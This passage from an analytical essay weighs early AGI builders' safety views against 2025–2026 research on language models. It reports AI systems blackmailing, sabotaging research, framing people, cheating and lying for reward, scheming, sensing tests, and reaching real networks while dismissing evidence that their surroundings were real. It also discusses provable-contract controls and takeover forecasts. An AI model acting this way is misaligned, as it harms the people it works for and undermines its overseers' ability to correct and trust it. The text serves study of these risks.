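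But mammals also feed and protect their young, and evolution gave them the attachments they need to do it. Octopuses are clever, yet they live mostly alone and sometimes eat each other. The pattern may have more to do with parental care than with intelligence, and an AGI would have no ancestors that raised young. Goertzel had argued in 2000 that AIs would lack animal aggression because they would not evolve as animals did, but the same reasoning implies that they would also lack animal warmth.

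Goertzel also accused the book of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim only about superintelligence built with anything remotely like current technology. Goertzel partly agrees with that claim, since he doesn't want to build AGI out of language models alone.

Goertzel granted in 2012 that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis might be true in principle. In the debate he called it "very dishonest and misleading", though he still thought that a highly intelligent machine with awful values could probably exist. He was unsure whether such machines made up a large share of possible intelligent machines. He said the claim that mattered was that people would actually build one, and Shapira agreed. Goertzel therefore objected mostly to how people use the thesis.

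On that practical question, he had spent much of the previous year on the mathematics of self-modification. He said he had a reasonably rigorous argument, based on fixed-point theorems, that a superintelligence which is already compassionate and has the right architecture will probably stay compassionate. A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged. In a much simplified version, each rewrite multiplies the machine's distance from good values by some number k, so that after n rewrites the distance is

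d_n = k^n · d_0

If k is 0.9, fifty rewrites shrink an error to about 0.5% of its original size, and if k is 1.1, they make it 117 times larger. Goertzel thought a superintelligence could keep k below 1, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He was more hopeful about goal drift than he had been in 2002. But he could not prove the same for the earlier stage, when a machine has only just reached human level and would find it much harder to model itself and the world.

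He also wondered whether a superintelligence that started out nasty would become kind anyway. "I've tried to convince myself it's the case and haven't quite managed to yet," he told Shapira. Coming from an optimist who had looked for such an argument, this is an important admission. Let c be the chance that the first AGI starts out compassionate, s the chance that its compassion survives, and r the chance that a nasty one turns kind. The chance of ending up with a kind superintelligence is then

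c · s + (1 − c) · r

Goertzel had an argument for a high s, at least once the machine is powerful enough, but none for r. If r is zero, the total can't be higher than c. The joke figure of a 3.14% chance of doom would then require c to be about 97% or more, unless people often survive a nasty superintelligence. That figure is hard to reconcile with his worry that whoever built the first AGI would be thinking about wealth and power instead of the good of humanity.

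Goertzel compared making c high to bringing up children, which he said was "not that hard" to do well. He has five, and the three who are adults turned out to be pretty nice people. Shapira objected that much of their compassion might have been built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for it was, and said an AGI's makers would have to design its motivations properly, with compassion among its top goals, before raising it through shared work. He thought this would be about as hard as other major engineering projects, such as bridges. But parents never have to design a child's capacity for love, because the child inherits it. An AGI's makers would have no inherited plan to follow, so his answer moves most of the problem from upbringing to design.

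Goertzel didn't want those goals to be rigid. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he pointed out that evolution gave people a drive to reproduce and people invented birth control. An AGI might similarly find ways around goals that its makers had fixed permanently. He said nobody would get guarantees, but he preferred a machine that changed its values slowly and carefully, keeping "high mutual information" with human values as those changed too. Mutual information measures how much one thing tells you about another, not how much they agree. If people approve of half of all possible actions, a machine that always agrees with them and a machine that always disagrees both share one bit of information with them per action. Goertzel obviously had the first machine in mind, but his measure doesn't distinguish it from the second.

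### OmegaClaw and the decentralized network

Goertzel's main project is Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve. He told Shapira that his team had spent three years making it run at scale and was now moving two decades of prototypes onto it. He presents the architecture as a safety measure because his team designs it to understand itself and reflect morally rather than to predict the next word.

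In 2026 the most active part of this work was OmegaClaw, an agent of about 200 lines written in Hyperon's own programming language. It connects a language model to the internet and to a symbolic memory that records what the agent did and why. If a user suggests an improvement, the agent will rewrite its own code during the conversation. Sometimes it breaks itself by doing this. At other times it completely misunderstands what the user wants and does something else.

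The team responded by having OmegaClaw clone itself and try each change on the clone first. This is a sensible precaution and the kind of learning from early systems that Goertzel had promised in 2010. Testing on the clone will show whether a change breaks the program, but a slight shift in the program's values would be much harder to spot. OmegaClaw didn't yet have the compassionate goal system that Goertzel was counting on, which he expected to add by the end of that summer. It also got much of its ability from a standard language model, so his case that Hyperon is safer than language models applied to only part of OmegaClaw.

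He said that the agent was not smart enough to be dangerous, except by helping people do dumb things. He also said that it was interesting partly because it was on the internet, and that a comparable system shut in a box would be less interesting. Novamente had been safe because it was weak and had little contact with the world. His newer agent is also weak, but it has contact with the world through the internet.

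Goertzel's other safety measure is to spread AGI over a worldwide network of machines with no central owner. He argued in 2025 that an AGI shaped by thousands or millions of people would be far less likely to end up with narrow and destructive goals. In the debate he contrasted this with Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin each controlling an early AGI. That is a fair reason to fear concentrated power, but a network that no government can seize is also hard for anyone to switch off. Anyone can also remove its safeguards, as with OpenCog's open code. When Shapira asked whether joining many selfish AIs together would make them safe, Goertzel said he was relying on the individual AIs to care, and he accepted that a network of minds could be malevolent too.

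Goertzel has both money and his reputation at stake in the claim that decentralized AGI is near and safe. SingularityNET, which he leads, launched a digital token in 2017 that later merged with others into one called ASI. According to Shapira, ASI tokens were worth $541 million in total on the day of the debate. SingularityNET pays developers with tokens it kept back. Goertzel's new venture, OpenBGI, might charge professionals about $500 a month, and the system would convert their payments into tokens in the background. Anyone who comes to believe the claim has a reason to buy the token. Goertzel's financial stake doesn't make him insincere, because by his own account he has wanted a decentralized AI since the early days of the web, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't hold the token.

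### Voss: no selfish gene

Voss changed his mind least. In the 2026 interview he called the idea that AI would kill everyone "nonsense", though he said he had written about the risks at length. He gave the same reasons as in 2005, except that he now spoke of an AGI having no "selfish gene". He didn't mention Omohundro's argument that a machine with almost any goal could try to survive in order to achieve it.

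He also thought the alignment problem was a by-product of bad technology. He said a language model that encourages a suicidal user does so because it is not smart enough to know what it is doing and because its makers trained it to be agreeable. This may explain some failures, but he also said that the makers of an AGI must train into it a system of values that promotes human flourishing. Getting the right values into a machine is the alignment problem, and greater intelligence doesn't solve it.

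Voss has a practical safeguard that the large companies lack. Half the staff of his company, Aigo, are what he calls AI psychologists, who teach the system like a young child and write tests for it. If they find that they taught it something harmful at "age three", they can go back, change the lesson and retrain it in minutes to a couple of hours. Each new version then goes through more than 20,000 tests to check that it still reacts as it should.

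Retraining that cheaply is an advantage if somebody notices the fault. But even if the tests were a fair sample of what a version will meet, one that passed all 20,000 could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.015%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Voss hopes to run a million copies of an AGI on cancer research. If each made a hundred decisions a day, together they could make up to 15,000 bad ones daily at that rate. And the tests are not a fair sample, because a child-level system can't yet face the choices that would tempt an adult-level one.

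Voss thought he could build an AI at the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he found the money, and he was looking for an investor. He said the big laboratories could not admit that language models were a dead end while their next round of funding depended on not seeing it. The same suspicion applies to a founder who tells potential investors that his own AGI is close and that fears about it are misplaced.

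### Omohundro: proof instead of trust

Omohundro moved much further, from recommending in 2007 that AIs be taught love and compassion to planning by September 2023 for machines that might be hostile. In *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), he and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called work on aligning neural networks valuable but inadequate for human safety. They argued that only mathematical proof could guarantee control of AGI. They traced the approach partly to a paper Omohundro wrote in 2013, so language models did not start his change of direction, but their growing ability to find proofs made the approach look more practical.

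The main tool is what Omohundro and Tegmark call a provable contract. As Omohundro, in *Regulating AGI* (2025), explained, it would stand between an AGI and whatever the AGI wants to use, such as a drone or a laboratory:

1. People write a rule in a formal language.
2. The AGI proposes an action, together with a proof that the action obeys the rule.
3. A small program on secure hardware checks the proof.
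4. The hardware carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy. One proof checker is only 708 lines of Python. In 2008 Omohundro warned that an AI would treat any barrier as another problem to solve. A correct proof checker is a barrier that extra intelligence doesn't help an AI get past, because no machine can prove a false statement.

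The rule is hard to write. A DNA-synthesis machine might, for example, require proof that an order matches no known pathogen. An AGI could design a new pathogen and supply a valid proof. To stop it, the rule would have to define what harms people, and that requires a formal model of human biology. Omohundro expected AI to help by translating textbooks into formal language. The formal versions are four to ten times as long, so a 500-page textbook would become 2,000 to 5,000 pages, and somebody would have to check that they meant the right thing. A proof can also fail because of the hardware. Omohundro gave the example of memory chips in which certain patterns of use flip bits that should stay the same, and engineers can forbid only the patterns they know about.

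The approach looks much better for software with a clear purpose, such as keeping out anyone without a password. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI could write code with a proof of its correctness in 82% of cases in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His team was using the method on the messaging app Signal.

In May 2024 Omohundro and Tegmark joined a larger group, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in proposing a family of such methods. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), called for AI systems to come with guarantees based on an explicit model of the world. Goertzel answered the same month with an essay titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". He was milder in 2026, when he told Shapira that making the world's software formally verifiable was a very good idea, though he wasn't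 convinced that it would guarantee against a rogue AGI. He said the bottleneck was that nobody had a workable formal model of the human world. This restates his best objection from 2010, which Tegmark and Omohundro had not resolved, since they left people to write the rules with help from AGI.

### Legg at a frontier laboratory

Of these four, only Legg has spent the years since 2015 at a company that builds leading language models. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trying to contain a very capable system was probably not a winning strategy, and that its makers had to make it deeply ethical from the start. He wanted a machine that understood the world and human ethics well and reasoned carefully about what to do, while people checked its reasoning.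 This position differs considerably from "Friendly AI is bunk" and is closer to Voss's than one might expect, except that Legg thought people had to specify the ethics and check the results.

In April 2025 Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, including Legg, published a plan called *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. It concentrates on two dangers, people who misuse an AI and an AI that knowingly acts against its developers' wishes. It proposes two lines of defence against the second. Developers first try to train a model with good aims, using other AIs to help people judge work that is too hard to judge alone. They then monitor the model and restrict its access in case the training has failed.

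The plan offers no proof of safety. It also assumes that AI will improve without large sudden jumps, so researchers can test their methods on one generation before the next arrives. Legg had feared such a jump in his Halloween scenario of 2009. His new position still fits his old argument that people can work properly on safety only once they know what kind of machine they are dealing with. His forecast has hardly moved. In December 2025, he said on DeepMind's podcast that there was an even chance of what he calls minimal AGI by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the mental tasks people typically can.

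### Who became more worried

Omohundro now trusts AGI less than he did in 2007. Legg was worried from the start and has turned the worry into a research programme. Goertzel expects a faster takeoff than he used to and has admitted gaps in his case, but he wants to speed up AGI development. Voss remains as confident as before.

What each man believed before 2010 best explains how he has read the evidence since. Legg and Omohundro already thought that a capable machine could be dangerous without malice, while Goertzel trusted in upbringing and Voss in reason. Goertzel, for instance, took training's effect on how language models behave as a hint that machines can learn values, but he blames the models' failings on their architecture. Working close to the most capable systems might explain Legg's caution, but not Omohundro's, since he runs a small safety organization rather than a frontier laboratory.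 Commercial interest could explain the views of Goertzel and Voss, who both need people to back their projects, but Legg had a company to sell too, and he never stopped saying that its product might be deadly.

Four people are a thin basis for any general conclusion. They divide into two pairs, and tossing a coin for each person would produce the same division one time in eight. With three explanations to try, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly by luck is about a third. The best-fitting explanation is also the least surprising, which is that people seldom give up a theory they have defended in public for twenty years.

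## Can values be taught? Evidence from language models

Goertzel, Hibbard and Wang all expected people to teach an AGI its values, but in the 2000s they had no machine capable of learning them. Companies now routinely teach values to language models. They first train a model to predict a huge amount of human writing (pretraining), then train it on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) and reward it for answers that score well (reinforcement learning). Goertzel planned a different upbringing for a different kind of machine, but his plan also depended on three things that researchers can now check: that the machine grasps what people mean, acts on what it grasps, and keeps doing so in situations nobody has taught it about.

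### Do the models grasp what people mean?

In his dispute with Yudkowsky over smiling faces, Hibbard said that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to use categories as people do, and he was largely right. Language models usually respond to what people mean rather than what they literally type, and they can easily tell a smiley face from a person.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that writers at MIRI should therefore conclude that alignment, getting an AI to pursue what people intend, is easier than they had thought. He agreed that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand people. But he said they had also described a separate problem, producing an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is, and had called that hard too. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, for instance, a genie asked to get somebody's mother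 out of a building throws her out. In a 2017 talk, MIRI's Nate Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI.

GPT-4, OpenAI's model that year, would make neither mistake. Barnett thought it could judge outcomes nearly as well as an ordinary person. Programmers could also read its judgements and use them as the function MIRI had wanted. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the outcomes.

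Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting the right values into the machine's preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it makes them a small target, which a machine is unlikely to hit by luck. He had told Goertzel much the same in 2003.

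The older disputes mostly support Yudkowsky. In 2003 he described a selfish AI that understood people very well, and in 2012 Muehlhauser drew the same distinction for Hibbard between understanding people and caring about them. Barnett still had a point, because Yudkowsky attributed the problem in his example of the fifteen training pictures to the trainers' failure to specify a category, and that failure now looks much easier to avoid. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, whom Barnett quoted, also conceded that the two of them had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match people at general science.

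The more useful question is whether a model's understanding helps anyone build a safe machine. A sceptic in the comments on Barnett's post said that a program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what was good, but nobody would call this progress. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model's understanding can be part of the system that acts. Another MIRI writer asked for concrete examples of how good language skills would help.

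One commenter suggested making AI systems think in written words so that people could read their reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning this way has become less dependable. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic has since used a model's understanding in another way, by having the model write and correct the lessons for its own training.

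### Does a model that knows better act better?

Loosemore thought that a machine intelligent enough to understand its makers' intentions would notice when it was violating them and stop. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) produced a fairly direct counterexample in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without any warning to the user.

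Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It said that AIs should enslave humans, gave violent advice and praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

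Betley and colleagues found that training a model on secure code did not make it broadly harmful, and neither did training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In their most informative control, the model learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class, and this model did not become broadly harmful either. So the code itself was not enough, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind it made the difference. The model trained to slip security holes into trusting users' programs seems to have learned to be a treacherous assistant in general.

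GPT-4o also scored each answer in this experiment for harm, from 0 to 100, so an unaltered copy of the model could identify the retrained copy's answers as harmful. The retrained model probably kept this ability, since it still refused openly harmful requests, but the ability did not prevent it from giving harmful answers.

The experiment is limited evidence of danger. A model that praises tyranny when asked a question has not acted on that view, and Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict practical harm. The bad behaviour was scattered and served no plan, unlike that of Yudkowsky's selfish AI. It was also fairly easy to reduce. In other researchers' work that Betley and colleagues cite, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure, and a little further training on harmless examples weakened it considerably.

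But developers can teach a model to misbehave without meaning to. A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to get a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Betley and colleagues, a 2025 study by Mia Taylor and others found that models trained to cheat in this way on harmless tasks also began to misbehave more widely.

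Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that taught ChatGPT to give answers people like. Goertzel planned something similar for Novamente, whose teachers would give it pleasure when it behaved well. In lectures in November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano argued that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that they increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself, and his conclusion goes against OpenAI's commercial interest.

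Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, doubts that today's models are pursuing hidden long-term goals. On *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described them as mostly seeking reward. He added that a model with a lasting goal of its own could, in principle, behave in exactly the same way. If so, observers can't tell the two apart from that behaviour, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised with Goertzel in 2003.

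### Do the lessons carry over?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that its own models and other companies' sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent with access to a company's e-mail learns that a man is about to wipe the agent and that he is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared methods of trying to train this behaviour out of older Claude models.

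The three kinds of temptation were blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in 22% of the time on average. The obvious remedy was to train it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing very similar temptations, but this worked surprisingly badly. The table shows the results, with training text measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| What the model learned from | Training text | How often it gave in |
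|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| An AI refusing similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI refusing them and reasoning about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advising people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice in the last row, a person described a reasonable aim that they could reach by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the AI helped them think it through. Unlike in the test, the AI itself faced no temptation and took no action, but training on this advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about cases like those in the test.

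On a broader automated check for bad behaviour, the model trained on advice did best, and training on test-like cases brought no real improvement. Anthropic had already released a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had trained partly on such cases. The model almost never blackmailed anybody in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Testing it only on cases like those in its training would have been badly misleading.

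Training on stories also helped. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on its pretraining data, which includes a lot of science fiction about murderous machines. So they had models write stories about AIs that behave well, and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In one experiment, training on this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

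Some of the good behaviour seems to belong to a character rather than to the model as a whole. In the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 gave in more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Anyone who can change the name in the instructions can therefore get round part of such a safeguard.

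In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had models read documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models that had read different documents could learn different values from it. Yudkowsky was right that his fifteen pictures could not settle which rule the machine would learn, but the machine's other knowledge may settle it. Teachers can use this if they know which background leads to which rule.

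Anthropic sells Claude and was reporting its own success, but its staff have also published less flattering conclusions. Lindsey, who works on its interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of lessons and highlighted those that carried over best to new situations, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. Together they suggest that values can carry over but that developers can't yet count on it.

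Even if an agent gives in to temptation only 1% of the time, its chance of giving in at least once over 100 independent temptations is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Kutasov and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 on these tests, but they say that this doesn't guarantee safety in other situations. *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk that the research group FAR.AI posted, reported that training significantly reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, but didn't eliminate it. The speaker also found that more capable models tend to be more aware of their situation, which can include realizing that they are being tested.

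### General values and drift

Goertzel guessed in 2002 that abstract values would survive better than particular ones. The Claude experiments support part of this, because general reasons carried over further than particular refusals. But those reasons concerned honesty, human oversight and not using people, which are much closer to his Hard values than his Easy ones. Nobody has taught a language model to create and preserve patterns and then tested whether kindness to humans followed. The results fit Yudkowsky's view at least as well, since in 2001 he put learning what is right ahead of theories about particular decisions.

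One of Goertzel's worries has so far proved exaggerated. He feared that by the time a machine had the concepts of life and happiness, its mind might be too complex for teachers to influence. Language models learn these concepts in pretraining, before anyone teaches them how to behave, and they remain very easy to influence afterward. But bad lessons influence them too. In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt wanted to protect OpenCog's friendliness by embedding it in a network of related concepts. GPT-4o's values seem to be connected in a similar way, and training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code shifted many of them at once.

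The experiments are much weaker evidence about goal drift. Goertzel was thinking of a machine that rewrites its own code many times and judges each change itself, whereas people choose a language model's training, test the result and can go back to an earlier version if they dislike it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their lessons lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the lessons. It would be stronger evidence if the effects lasted through training that rewarded something else. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

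The difference is shrinking, however, because models now do some of the teaching. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used, then compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this revision, the trained model gave in 19% of the time instead of about 1%. So a model that sometimes blackmailed people could still write the lessons that nearly eliminated this behavior. This is a good answer to the MIRI writer who had asked how language skills would help, because Anthropic used the model's understanding, which was better than its conduct, to improve that conduct.

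The drift that Goertzel described starts with an error in the machine's judgement. Claude's judgement was good enough for this task, and the constitution gave it a fixed standard. People also supervised the process, and they avoided using Claude Opus 4 as the writer because it was more prone to the behaviour they were trying to remove.

By August 2026 Anthropic had handed more of the work to a Claude system, which it said searched the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them and kept the ones that worked. According to *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in the German *Digital Magazin*, the system improved models' scores on all ten kinds of misbehaviour it worked on, without making the models less capable. The gains were on benchmarks for those ten faults, so they might be as narrow as the improvement in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

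A model that teaches another can also pass on more than anyone intended. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers had it produce sequences of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned. The effect depended on the teacher and the student starting from the same or a very similar model, so it may not pass easily between very different ones. But the experiment shows that one model can change another's values through material that a human inspector would have approved.

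### The case for optimism

Some well-informed people have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), which disagrees with them, reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He wrote that alignment was much easier than expected because people can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. He also wrote that models understand human values "fairly innately" because they learn from what people write, a point Hibbard would have liked. A month after Garriga-Alonso left, David Dalrymple, who had led the 2024 proposal for AI with guarantees and works for a British government agency rather than a company with a product to defend, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. It fell from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made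 no further progress.

Christiano, by contrast, in November 2026 put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His figure and Dalrymple's measure different things, since people might survive a takeover and Christiano hoped they would build more carefully. Even so, the two disagreed widely after watching the same technology.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the fullest argument for optimism in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They have a commercial interest in the argument because they run Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI developers. They open the essay by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world.

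Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having children but produced a taste for things like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution could shape a brain only through genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. A person raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will almost certainly come to agree, and in this sense "you do get what you train for".

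They also say that the bad behaviour in Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is rare and looks human rather than alien. Millions of people use language models every day in situations that were not in the training data, and almost never catch one plotting to kill everybody. If a colleague brings home-made cookies to the office, it is logically possible that they are poisoned, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

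This is a strong reply to anyone who says that training can't instil decent behaviour at all. Kutasov and colleagues' results support it, and so does most people's experience of using the models. The insecure-code experiment also fits the point about human behaviour, because praising the Nazis is a human fault. But that is little reassurance when the machine might become far more powerful than any person. The experiment also counts against the claim that you get what you train for, because Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it also expressed contempt for humanity.

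The comparison to a colleague's cookies is a weaker argument. People trust a colleague partly because they know a lot about what colleagues want, and because a colleague caught poisoning coworkers would go to prison. Developers have trained a language model specifically to seem helpful, so its helpfulness gives them less evidence of what it would do if it no longer needed their approval.

The example of lending at interest also proves less than Barnett and colleagues want it to. Medieval Christian merchants grew up in such a culture. Many sincerely thought usury was a sin but still found ways to earn interest, for instance by hiding it in the exchange rate between two currencies. Their upbringing shaped their beliefs and what they were willing to call the transaction, but it had much less effect on what they did when enough money was at stake.

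## Does gradual building give enough warning? Evidence from 2025 and 2026

If developers can't yet count on taught values to hold, they need to notice when those values fail and still have time to act. Most of the builders expected to have that time. Goertzel and Hibbard thought machines would approach human intelligence gradually, and Wang hoped to learn from "baby AGIs". Legg's company later based its safety plan on the assumption that AI would improve without large sudden jumps. On this view, people would see what was wrong with early machines and then decide what to do next, collectively in Goertzel's four-step plan and through their governments in Hibbard's plan.

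### How fast the machines improved

The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single scale of general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data up to 1 September 2026, it found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without this training had gained 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, one about every 53 days. After the second, no model beat the previous record by much more than three points.

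This fits the builders' expectations fairly well. The public has had four years since ChatGPT to watch the machines improve, and researchers have had a long series of weaker models to study. In November 2026 Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about six points above the straight line and at the top of the range Epoch had projected, but a single high score doesn't establish a new trend.

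But a machine's abilities can change suddenly even when average scores rise steadily. Suppose a task takes 500 steps and any mistake ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed less than 1% of the time. At 99.9%, it will succeed 61% of the time. A dangerous ability could therefore appear abruptly while the index climbs at its usual rate.

Goertzel also thought people could hardly miss a machine as clever as a very clever person. That now looks doubtful, because AI abilities are so uneven. AI systems have proved famous conjectures, yet a November report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real tasks from its own work. A machine could become superhuman at AI research, the skill that matters most for a takeoff, while people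 still dismissed it because of its mistakes elsewhere.

### When AI does the research

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how much of the company's own research its AI agents could do unaided. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

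OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from changes in which tasks its researchers gave to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). People still supplied nearly all the important ideas. The researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with an agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

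So far the extra labour has had only a modest measured effect on OpenAI's progress. By October the typical researcher was running 5.7 working days' worth of agents every day, eleven times as much as in May. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch index. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch's trend. But most of the surge in agent use came near the end of this period, and many of its results will show up only in later models.

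METR, a group that evaluates AI models for danger, gave a larger figure for Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. The project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario that forecasts a rapid takeoff.

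Whether such a speed-up leads to a hard takeoff depends on whether it feeds on itself. If research stayed at 1.7 times the old pace, ten years' worth of progress would take about six years. Suppose instead, as an invented example, that the pace doubles with every year's worth of progress. Then x years' worth takes

t = (1 − 2^(−x)) / (1.7 · ln 2)

years. The first year's worth would take about five months, the second two and a half, and all ten together about ten months. But discoveries may also get harder to make. If each year's worth of progress needed twice as much research as the one before, the two effects would cancel, and the ten years' worth would take six years again. Legg allowed for diminishing returns of this kind in 2011, and nobody has measured them well enough to rule out either case.

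Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They reach a date in 2027 even with a method that assumes no further acceleration. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest source was METR's estimate. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

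The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts have erred in both directions, which is a reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by November as much as METR's estimate implied. The project has not worked out why the model was wrong.

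A plan to slow down at the right moment requires someone to recognize that moment. People who follow the evidence for a living changed their forecasts by more than a year within three months. Goertzel's team would have had to judge the moment better than those forecasters did, while its own work was at stake.

None of this settles the dispute over a hard takeoff, because Yudkowsky's forecast of "days or hours" was about the step from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence. Slow progress up to that step is compatible with his forecast. OpenAI doesn't claim to know how to take the step safely. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company says it does not know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives the development of its own successors, without undue risk.

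### What the early systems revealed

Goertzel was right that people would learn about dangerous behaviour from machines too weak to do great harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but found that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

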